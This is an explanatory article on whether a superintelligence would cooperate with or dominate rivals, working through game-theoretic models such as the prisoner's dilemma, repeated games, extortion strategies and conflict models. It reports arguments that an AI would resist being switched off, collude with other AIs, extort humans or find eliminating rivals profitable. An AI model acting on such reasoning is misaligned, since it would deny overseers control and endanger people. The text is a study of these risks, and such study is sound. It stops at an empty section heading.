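# Whether a superintelligence would cooperate with or dominate intelligences that can still threaten it

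## The question and the games used to study it

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers in AI safety use tools from economics, international relations and evolutionary biology to study whether such an agent would cooperate with other intelligences or dominate them. Its conduct would depend on its goals alone if nobody could harm it, but as long as others can, it also has to consider how they might respond.

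A rival here is any other agent, human or artificial, that can do the superintelligence real harm. It need not be hostile or strong enough to win a fight. The superintelligence cooperates with a rival when it passes up something it could gain by attacking or taking from that rival, whatever its motive. It dominates rivals when it takes from them, subjugates them or eliminates them so that they can no longer refuse or resist.

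### The rivals and what could happen to them

Most discussions consider humans first, because they would build a superintelligence and could switch it off. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would try to end its dependence on people and then make sure they could not disable it. As long as it still needed human labour, it would have to work through people, for instance by paying them or influencing their leaders.

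Other AIs of similar strength are a separate case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one advanced system over millions of running instances. A world with one superintelligence could soon contain several, working for different owners. An outcome is called unipolar if one agent ends up with decisive power and multipolar if several do.

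A superintelligence might also have to deal with its own copies, or with agents it has built to act for it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects each copy to go on protecting itself even though they all start out with the same goals, because it can be surer of its own commitment to those goals than of any other copy's. The superintelligence might also have to consider agents it has not yet met, which may be stronger than it is. It would not know their goals or strength, or even whether they exist.

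The superintelligence could treat any of these rivals in five ways, ranging from mild to severe. In fair trade, both sides gain and either may refuse. Restraint means leaving a rival alone even though the superintelligence would gain something by attacking. Under taxation, the superintelligence lets the rival live and work but regularly takes a share of what it produces. Under subjugation, it also decides how the rival lives. Elimination removes the rival permanently, which rules out any later dealings with it. Taxation is hard to classify because it is a bargain if the rival could fight or leave but prefers to give up the share, and domination if the rival has no such choice.

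Two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. One keeps its promises because breaking them would do it more harm than good, while another keeps them because it values honesty or cares about the other party. Game-theoretic arguments concern cooperation that benefits the agent, with no affection or scruples assumed. Such cooperation can be fragile. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would cooperate with humans as long as it expected to calculate more digits that way, and would turn on them once it expected to calculate more by destroying them.

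The two motives can be hard to separate, because an agent may have a selfish reason to change what it values. Bostrom notes that an AI could miss good deals if partners did not trust it, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the same idea to threats, noting that an agent could give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it too, and reveal that desire so that others hesitate to harm it.

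### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

The case for expecting domination starts from the usefulness of power. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot built to win as many chess games as possible. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines. Its goal includes no penalty for any harm these actions cause.

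Bostrom turned this into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent agent need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, including survival, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, would help with almost any final goal. Bostrom adds that such an agent would in many situations have reason to eliminate threats to itself, and that human beings are both possible threats and physical resources. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

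Accepting the argument in full does not establish that a superintelligence would attack. Omohundro's list of ways to get other agents' resources runs from trade to murder, and wanting more resources does not determine which one an agent would choose. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) narrows the choice with a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. In each region the agent chooses actions, which can use or yield resources, and it aims for the final state it values most. Extra resources can only add to its options. So if the agent does not care about the state of a region, and extraction there yields at least as many resources as it uses, the agent loses nothing by stripping the region and usually gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such agents will trade and cooperate only while this brings in more than force would.

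However, their model has only one decision-maker, so it can represent a rival's resistance only as a fixed feature of the environment. The gains from using force depend on how hard the other side fights back, and Bostrom conceded that the possible existence of other powerful agents complicates his thesis in ways nobody yet fully understands.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses Robert Powell's example of two countries disputing a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the stronger country would win a war with a probability of 80%, and each would suffer losses of 10 from fighting. War is then worth 70 to the stronger side (80 minus 10) and 10 to the weaker (20 minus 10). Any division that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 leaves both at least as well off as fighting,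 because they avoid the losses of war. If the stronger side were instead a superintelligence that would win with a probability of 99% and suffer losses of only 1, it could expect 98 from war and would reject any deal that left its rival more than 2. Both sides would still do better by bargaining, but the rival gets worse terms as it becomes less able to harm the superintelligence.

Clifton draws on the political scientist James Fearon for the usual explanations of why rational parties sometimes fight. The parties may have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff. The stakes may be hard to divide. Or the parties may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The commitment problem is especially serious with an AI that is still growing stronger. Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving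 AI to hold only until the AI has the capabilities to take over.

### Three games with the same two moves

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Few of the situations it describes are pure conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) look at games in which two players each have two moves. There are 144 such games when they are classified by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common.

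Three of these games come up often. In each, the players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting means gaining more for oneself at the expense of a player who cooperates, which here usually means attacking the other player or taking what it has. In the tables, the superintelligence's payoff comes first and the rival's second. The payoffs include everything the players care about, so a player prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

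**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Superintelligence defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By defecting, the superintelligence gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Defection is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning that it does better by defecting whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have described relations between humans and AIs as a game of this kind.

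Both players can end up defecting even when only one is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes such a game. Suppose that humans would get only 2, instead of 5, from attacking a peaceful superintelligence, so they prefer mutual restraint. Defection is still the superintelligence's dominant strategy. If humans know this, they do better by defecting too, because they then get 1 instead of 0.

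**Stag hunt**

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Superintelligence defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can bring down a stag together or chase hares separately. With these payoffs, which are Clifton's, a player gains nothing by betraying a cooperator, since it would get 2 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + *q* from defecting, so it should cooperate if *q* is above one half. Talking can help because, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, a player who announces "stag" and is believed then has every reason to do as it said.

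**Chicken**

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cooperates | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Superintelligence defects | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Driving straight, or defecting, pays only if the other driver swerves, and if both defect the result is a disaster for both. There are two equilibria in which one player defects and the other yields, but the rules don't determine which player does which. In a third equilibrium, both act at random. With these numbers, each defects one time in ten, and they collide once in a hundred encounters. Clifton notes a danger peculiar to this game, which is that both drivers may commit to driving straight at the same time. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first.

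So the same two moves lead to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, to either mutual peace or mutual defection in the stag hunt, and to one-sided submission or a crash in chicken. Clifton distinguishes two pressures behind these results, greed and fear. Greed is how much more a player gets by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with one. Fear is how much more it gets by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so both push towards attack. In the stag hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so the players may need only reassurance. In chicken, greed is 1 and fear is −9, so a player that expects an attack does better to give way.

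Anyone who predicts how a superintelligence would behave assumes some such payoffs, knowingly or not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the physicist Frank Tipler, who holds that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. In these terms, he claims that greed is near zero or negative. If he were right, the prisoner's dilemma would be the wrong model, though fear could still start a war. If a surprise attack would disarm the victim, fear is high for both sides. If humans could do terrible damage even while losing, the game looks more like chicken. The argument from instrumental convergence does not determine these payoffs.

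### Research on cooperation among AIs

The research programme that applies this kind of analysis to AI systems is called cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues proposed it as a separate field that would study how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. They take the agents' preferences as given. Giving a machine its owner's preferences is a different problem, usually called alignment, and solving it would not remove conflicts between owners.

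Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, show that even agents whose goals are nearly right can end up with a very bad outcome. In their example, two AIs provide a service together. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service's quality is the lower of the two. Each AI's payoff is the service's quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level. If they tie, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. The same incentive to go one lower exists at every level until both reach 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. With more quality levels, the result would be the same even if the bonus were tiny compared with what is at stake.

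Clifton's agenda focuses on catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, including war and extortion. He doubts that a unipolar outcome is clearly preferable, even though a single dominant actor would have nobody left to fight, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AIs into three kinds: miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together), and collusion (AIs cooperate when people do not want them to). *Institutional AI (2026)*, a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, draws on this division. Collusion matters because a superintelligence could cooperate faithfully with other AIs in ways that harm humans.

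A superintelligence might also play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, a situation human players hardly ever face. The two reason alike and will probably choose alike, so the realistic outcomes seem to be 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, which is a reason to cooperate. The standard analysis still recommends defection, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld connect this to a long dispute in philosophy between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcome one should expect if one does it, and so favours cooperation between copies, while causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, and so favours defection.

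### Playing once and playing again

The games above are all one-shot, meaning the players meet only once. In repeated play they meet again, and each can respond to what the other did before. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The players sometimes cooperated, although the equilibrium would have required them to defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash replied that this showed nothing about how to play the game once. He also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no known end. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate there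 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

To compare payoffs at different times, theorists use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. An endless series of 3s starting now is worth 30. With a factor of 0.5, the same series is worth 6. Impatience is one reason to discount, and Nash saw that a constant risk of the game ending has the same effect. If the game has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, a perfectly patient player should act as if its discount factor were 0.9.

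When the discount factor is high enough, self-interested players can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting would lose each of them too much in later rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld caution that some games, such as nuclear war, are never repeated. In Nash's version, the players also have no control over the risk that the game ends, whereas a superintelligence that could eliminate its rival could end the game itself.

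## Repeated dealings between unequal players

Suppose for now that neither player can remove the other, so they keep playing the prisoner's dilemma until chance ends the game. Each can then punish a betrayal by refusing to cooperate afterwards. Whether this threat restrains a superintelligence depends on how much it would lose if cooperation ended and how much it cares about later rounds.

### The threat of ending cooperation

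Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T (temptation) is what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) is what that cooperator gets. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0.

A player using the strategy known as grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on always defects. Suppose the rival plays this way, and write δ for the superintelligence's discount factor. If the superintelligence always cooperates, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

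δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the superintelligence defects, it gains 2 in this round but loses 2 in every later one. At a discount factor of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the superintelligence would defect.

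The threat is also credible. Once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone, so the rival has no reason to stop punishing.

Threats of this kind can sustain many arrangements besides steady cooperation. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) sets out the general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem. If some pattern of moves would give both players higher average payoffs than they would get in the equilibrium of the one-shot game, then the repeated game has an equilibrium with those averages, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

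Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose the rival always cooperates, while the superintelligence cooperates in half the rounds and defects in the rest. The superintelligence then averages 4 and the rival 1.5. Both do better than the 1 they would get from permanent defection, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this pattern. The superintelligence could defect in almost two thirds of the rounds, which would raise its average to nearly 4.33 and leave the rival barely more than 1.

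The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but, as Roemheld points out, not that the players will cooperate. Permanent defection by both sides is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Even players who both want to cooperate may disagree about which of the many possible arrangements to adopt.

The theorem also assumes that players cannot change partners. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies players who can leave and start again with a new partner who knows nothing about their past. A player could then betray one partner after another without suffering the punishment. In one of the paper's examples, each player receives 8 a round when both cooperate fully, and a player who betrays a full cooperator receives 17.

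The remedy is to build up trust slowly. In the example, new partners get 1 each in the first round, 2 each in the second and 8 each from the third round on. A player who betrays its partner in the second round gets 11, but then has to start again with someone else. Repeating this brings an average of 6 per round. Waiting until the third round to betray brings about 6.7, which is still less than the 8 from continued cooperation. A superintelligence that could keep dealing with people under new identities would pose the same problem, and people might have to make every newcomer earn their trust gradually.

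### When the rival's punishment is weak

So far, both players have lost the same amount when cooperation ends, but a superintelligence might do almost as well alone. Suppose it gets 2.8 when both sides defect, instead of 1. It still gains 2 immediately by betraying the other player, but now loses only 0.2 in each later round. Cooperation therefore lasts only if the later rounds together count at least ten times as much as the present one, which raises the threshold to 2/2.2, or about 0.91.

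The table shows how the threshold changes with the superintelligence's payoff after cooperation ends, with T fixed at 5 and R at 3. The last column assumes that a player discounts the future only because the game might end, and gives the average length the game must have for that player to cooperate.

| Payoff after cooperation ends | Loss per round | Lowest sufficient discount factor | Average length of game |
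|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 3 or more | none | none | none |

If the superintelligence gets 3 or more on its own, no amount of patience will make it cooperate, however willing its rival is. It loses nothing when cooperation ends, so it has no reason to give up the immediate gain.

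A weak rival could try to change the other two payoffs instead. Suppose the superintelligence still gets 2.8 on its own, but the rival hands over what it has in small instalments, so that a betrayal brings only 3.2 rather than 5. The threshold falls back to 0.5. If a betrayal still brings 5 but the rival can make cooperation worth 4 to the superintelligence, the threshold is about 0.45.

Unequal arrangements can also last where equal ones would fail. Suppose the superintelligence would get 3.5 on its own. It would reject steady cooperation at 3, but exploiting the rival in every other round gives it 4 on average and the rival 1.5. Both prefer this to a complete break, so by the folk theorem, patient players can sustain it. The rival's loss is what the previous section called a tax, which it accepts in order to survive. If the superintelligence could get more than 4.33 on its own, no pattern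 of moves would satisfy it and still leave the rival better off than under permanent defection.

### An experiment with unequal partners

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) develops a general theory of repeated cooperation between unequal players and tests it on people. In the main game, each player receives tokens every round and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the pool equally. With two players and productivities between 1 and 2, each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair.

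They proved that if any strategies can sustain full cooperation in such a game, grim trigger can too. The condition is the one derived above, applied to each player separately. Suppose both players have a productivity of 1.6 and receive 50 tokens each. A player gets 80 if both contribute everything, 90 if it alone contributes nothing, and 50 if neither contributes. The threshold is (90 − 80)/(90 − 50), or 0.25.

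Suppose one player receives 75 tokens and the other 25. The richer player still gets 80 from full cooperation, but it gets 95 if only the other player contributes and 75 if neither does, so its threshold is 15/20, or 0.75. If it receives 80 of the 100 tokens, it gets 80 with or without cooperation, so no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. Hauser and colleagues showed that in every game of this type, once one player's share is large enough, the others have too little leverage to stop it from free-riding.

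Inequality can help when the players also differ in productivity. Suppose one has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3. With 50 tokens each, the less productive player is more tempted to hold back, because it gets less out of its contributions, and the threshold is 0.37. Giving 75 of the 100 tokens to the more productive player lowers the threshold to 0.23. If the less productive player has the 75 tokens instead, full cooperation is impossible, because that player would get 72.5 from it and can keep 75 by contributing nothing.

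The researchers recruited 436 people online for the experiment and paired them at random under five sets of conditions. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50% chance of being the last. The players knew each other's tokens and productivity and saw each other's contributions after every round. The thresholds in the table follow from the condition above, and the last two columns give the results for the 203 pairs that finished.

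| Condition | Tokens | Productivity | Threshold | Share of tokens contributed | Gain over starting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 / 50 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal tokens | 75 / 25 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 / 50 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| More productive player richer | 75 / 25 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
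| Less productive player richer | 25 / 75 | 1.9 / 1.3 | none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were lowest in the two conditions with the highest thresholds. When the less productive player was richer, it contributed only 39.7% of its tokens, while its poorer partner contributed 62.9%. In about one round in eight, each player contributed 25 tokens, everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had.

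The result for unequal tokens is more surprising, because a threshold of 0.75 should be within reach in a game of at least 20 rounds. Mistakes may explain this. Under grim trigger, a single slip ends cooperation for ever. In computer simulations with occasional slips, cooperation depended on a more forgiving strategy, win-stay lose-shift, under which both players hold back for one round after a slip and then cooperate again. Because this punishment is much milder, the threshold rises to (T − R)/(R − P). For two equal players it is 10/30, or 0.33. The richer of two unequal players would gain 15 by cheating and lose only 5 in the round of punishment, so the punishment cannot deter it from cheating.

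A superintelligence would presumably be both richer and more productive than its human partners, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If the richer player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other has 1.3, cooperation remains possible until the richer player has about 93% of the tokens, compared with 80% when both have a productivity of 1.6. A superintelligence with 99% would still exceed the limit. The game may also favour the weaker player more than real life would, because its rules divide the pool equally and neither player can seize the other's tokens.

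Whether inequality helps a group also depends on the kind of project. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns grow steadily with contributions, but that it lowered the total when the project paid off only once contributions passed a threshold.

### How extortion works

Grim trigger can hold an unequal arrangement in place, but the players must first settle on one. A player might prefer to impose its own terms. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player can do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though both have the same moves and payoffs.

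Their strategies need to remember only the last round. They consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. An extortioner chooses the probabilities so that, over a long game, its average score and its opponent's obey the relation

extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1).

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, so each side of the equation measures how much more than that a player gets. The number χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If it is 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

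The next table shows one strategy with an extortion factor of 3. The third column compares the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, with its new probability of cooperating. The fourth column is the extortioner's payoff above 1 in that round minus three times the opponent's payoff above 1.

| Last round | Probability of cooperating now | Change from last move | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × opponent's gain |
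|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change is exactly 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. The numbers in the last column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times its opponent's. This is true however the opponent plays. Press and Dyson proved the same result with matrix determinants, so they named the wider family zero-determinant strategies.

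The opponent can still decide how large both gains are. If it always defects, the game soon settles into mutual defection and both players get 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, while the opponent averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Because the two scores rise and fall together, the opponent does best by cooperating in every round.

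A greedier extortioner gets more from an opponent that gives in, but the opponent has less incentive to give in. With an extortion factor of 5, the best scores are 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the opponent. As the factor grows without limit, these scores approach 4.33 and 1, the same limits as in the folk theorem. With a factor of 1, the terms are fair, and one of the resulting strategies is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

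A more sophisticated player will not necessarily dominate a simpler one, because extortion requires only four fixed probabilities and a memory of one round. Press and Dyson also proved that an opponent gains no advantage from a longer memory. A weak rival could therefore use the same strategy against a superintelligence, provided that the rival's refusal to cooperate would hurt the superintelligence.

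The extortioner's advantage comes from not adapting. Press and Dyson observe that an opponent that adjusts its play only to raise its own score will eventually cooperate fully. An opponent that thinks the extortioner might change course can instead refuse and accept a loss in the hope of better terms. The game then becomes an ultimatum, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

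### Whether extortion pays

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this on 60 German students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, a tenth of the numbers used here.

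Some students played against an extortionate program, either a strong version with a factor of 3 or a milder one. Others played against one of two generous programs. A generous strategy enforces a similar relation between the two players' scores, but the relation starts from the payoff for mutual cooperation. When the scores fall short of that payoff, the generous player bears more of the shortfall. Against all four programs, the students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

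The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents but less than the generous programs. The strong version made €0.192 a round, about half the €0.37 it could have expected from an opponent that always cooperated. The two generous programs made about €0.24. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion did not cooperate at all. Against the strong version, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

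Many of the students may have refused because they cared about fairness, and over half said equality influenced their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022), which reanalysed data from an experiment of this kind, also casts doubt on whether self-interest alone explains how people adapt. A rival that cared only about its own payoff might be easier to extort than a person.

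People also resist less when resistance seems pointless. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), the games were longer and the players knew they were facing a computer. They eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs scored higher on average than they would have through mutual cooperation. A superintelligence that people believed would never yield might therefore get its way more often than the German results suggest.

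Real differences in power help an extortioner too. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) describes games between people in which the stronger player could replace a partner. Of 29 stronger players, 13 extorted their partners. These 13 earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while the stronger players who did not extort earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often try to extort but succeed only where extortion is part of an equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts made cooperation break down.

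A player that cares about being ahead might extort others even when doing so lowers its own payoff. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), human extortioners earned less than generous players unless winning brought a bonus of €10. With the bonus, they did not give in when their partners punished them. A superintelligence that valued dominance for its own sake would be in a similar position, but one that wanted only resources would have to consider how much it would lose to resistance.

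Extortion works badly between two extortioners. If each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, each player's gain must be nine times itself, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Both players therefore end up with 1. Neither ever cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so after the first such round both defect from then on. A superintelligence facing its own copy, or another AI with the same strategy, would do worse than two players using tit for tat. It could avoid this by recognising such opponents and treating them differently. *The Art of War* (2015) cites work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies can be effective if players can identify their opponents, although in general other strategies can displace them from a population.

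An opponent can also make extortion unprofitable without being an extortioner itself. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies "unbending" strategies, which include some generous ones. Against a player committed to an unbending strategy, an extortioner's own score falls as its extortion factor rises, so it does best by offering fair terms.

For example, suppose the opponent plays a generous strategy that makes its own average fall short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner's. An extortioner with a factor of 3 then averages only 2.2 a round, and its opponent 1.4. The extortioner could have averaged close to 3 by offering fair terms. By refusing to give in, the opponent lowers its own average by about 0.5 and the extortioner's by about 1.5.

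The outcome thus depends on which player can commit to a strategy. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, an opponent who adapts should give in, but if the opponent's strategy is fixed, an extortioner who adapts should become fair. Commitment brings the same advantage in the game of chicken. When Chen and Fu let both players adapt, unbending players could still bring about fairness even if they learned quickly, as long as they kept some of their resistance.

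Chen and Fu also found that extortion can fail outright in a prisoner's dilemma where T + S is less than 2P, meaning that one-sided exploitation leaves the two players with less in total than mutual defection does. In their example, T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −3. A player using win-stay lose-shift outscores any extortioner in this game, and both score below zero. Conflicts in which an attack destroys more than the attacker gains could have this structure.

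No single strategy is best against everyone. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies, none of which performed well across the different settings. A superintelligence might be better than its rivals at working out whom it is facing and choosing a strategy to match, which would be more useful than knowing how to extort.

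Resistance also works only if it hurts the extortioner. In the standard game, an opponent that stops cooperating can hold an extortioner to a payoff of 1, which is 2 less than fair cooperation would bring. If a superintelligence can get 2.8 on its own, the same refusal leaves it only 0.2 below the fair outcome, while the unbending rival still loses 2, ten times as much.

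## Why a patient player may prefer to eliminate a rival

A threat to stop cooperating works only if the rival is still there to carry it out. In the repeated games discussed so far, both players return for every round with the same moves and payoffs, whatever happened in the previous one. If one player can eliminate the other, this is no longer guaranteed, and patience can make attacking more attractive.

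Suppose cooperation brings the superintelligence 3 in every round, as before. It could instead fight now, gain nothing this round because of losses from fighting, and get 4 in every later round because it has taken over what the rival had. With a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and fighting 4. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and fighting 36. The two are equal at 0.75, and a superintelligence more patient than that does better by fighting. This reverses the result under grim trigger, where it cooperated only if it was patient enough.

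### Arms, output and the value of winning

The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas modeled this reversal in their 2000 paper *Conflict Without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. Two equal players each divide their resources between arms and useful output. Arms produce nothing, but a player's chance of winning a war equals its share of all the arms. Once both have armed, they either divide the output or fight over it. War destroys part of the output, and the winner takes the share that survives, φ (phi).

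In a single period, settling always beats war, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two countries disputing a territory. Each side gets what it would expect from war plus half of what war would destroy. With an output of 100 and a φ of 0.8, equally armed players would expect 40 each from war and get 50 each by settling.

The players still arm, because the better-armed one can demand a larger share. In equilibrium, each spends a fraction φ/(1 + φ) of its resources on arms, or 44% when φ is 0.8. They spend more when war is less destructive.

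In a two-period version of the model, each player's resources in the second period are γ (gamma) times the output it held at the end of the first. If the players settle in the first period, they both arm again in the second. If they fight, the loser is gone and the winner can turn all its resources into output. The table gives each player's expected results when first-period output is 100, φ is 0.8 and γ is 1.

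| Expected amount per player | Settle | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| First-period output | 50 | 40 |
| Second-period resources | 50 | 40 |
| Second-period spending on arms | 22.2 | 0 |
| Second-period output | 27.8 | 40 |
| Total output over both periods | 77.8 | 80 |

Fighting comes out slightly ahead. In general, both players prefer war when

φ(1 + γ) > 1 + γ/(1 + φ).

The left side is what war yields over the two periods per unit of first-period output, and the right side is what settlement yields. When γ is 1, the condition holds if φ is above 0.78, so the players prefer war if it destroys less than about 22% of output. When γ is 4, they prefer war if it destroys less than about 32%.

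The players expect to gain from war because nobody has to arm in the second period. The winner takes everything the loser had, but each player is as likely to lose its resources as to double them, so the transfer is worth nothing on average. In the example, the two players lose 20 to war in each period and save 44.4 in arms. If they could bind themselves to disarm after settling, each would get 100 in total and neither would want to fight.

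A discount factor multiplies everything in the second period, so a patient player behaves like one that expects more growth. A player that expects resources to quadruple (γ = 4) but gives the second period half weight has a limit of about 28%, the same as a player that expects them to double (γ = 2) and gives it full weight. If the first player were more patient, its limit would rise towards 32%. But the limit never goes above about 38%, however large γ is, because the damage also shrinks the resources the winner starts the second period with.

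### A longer game and a laboratory test

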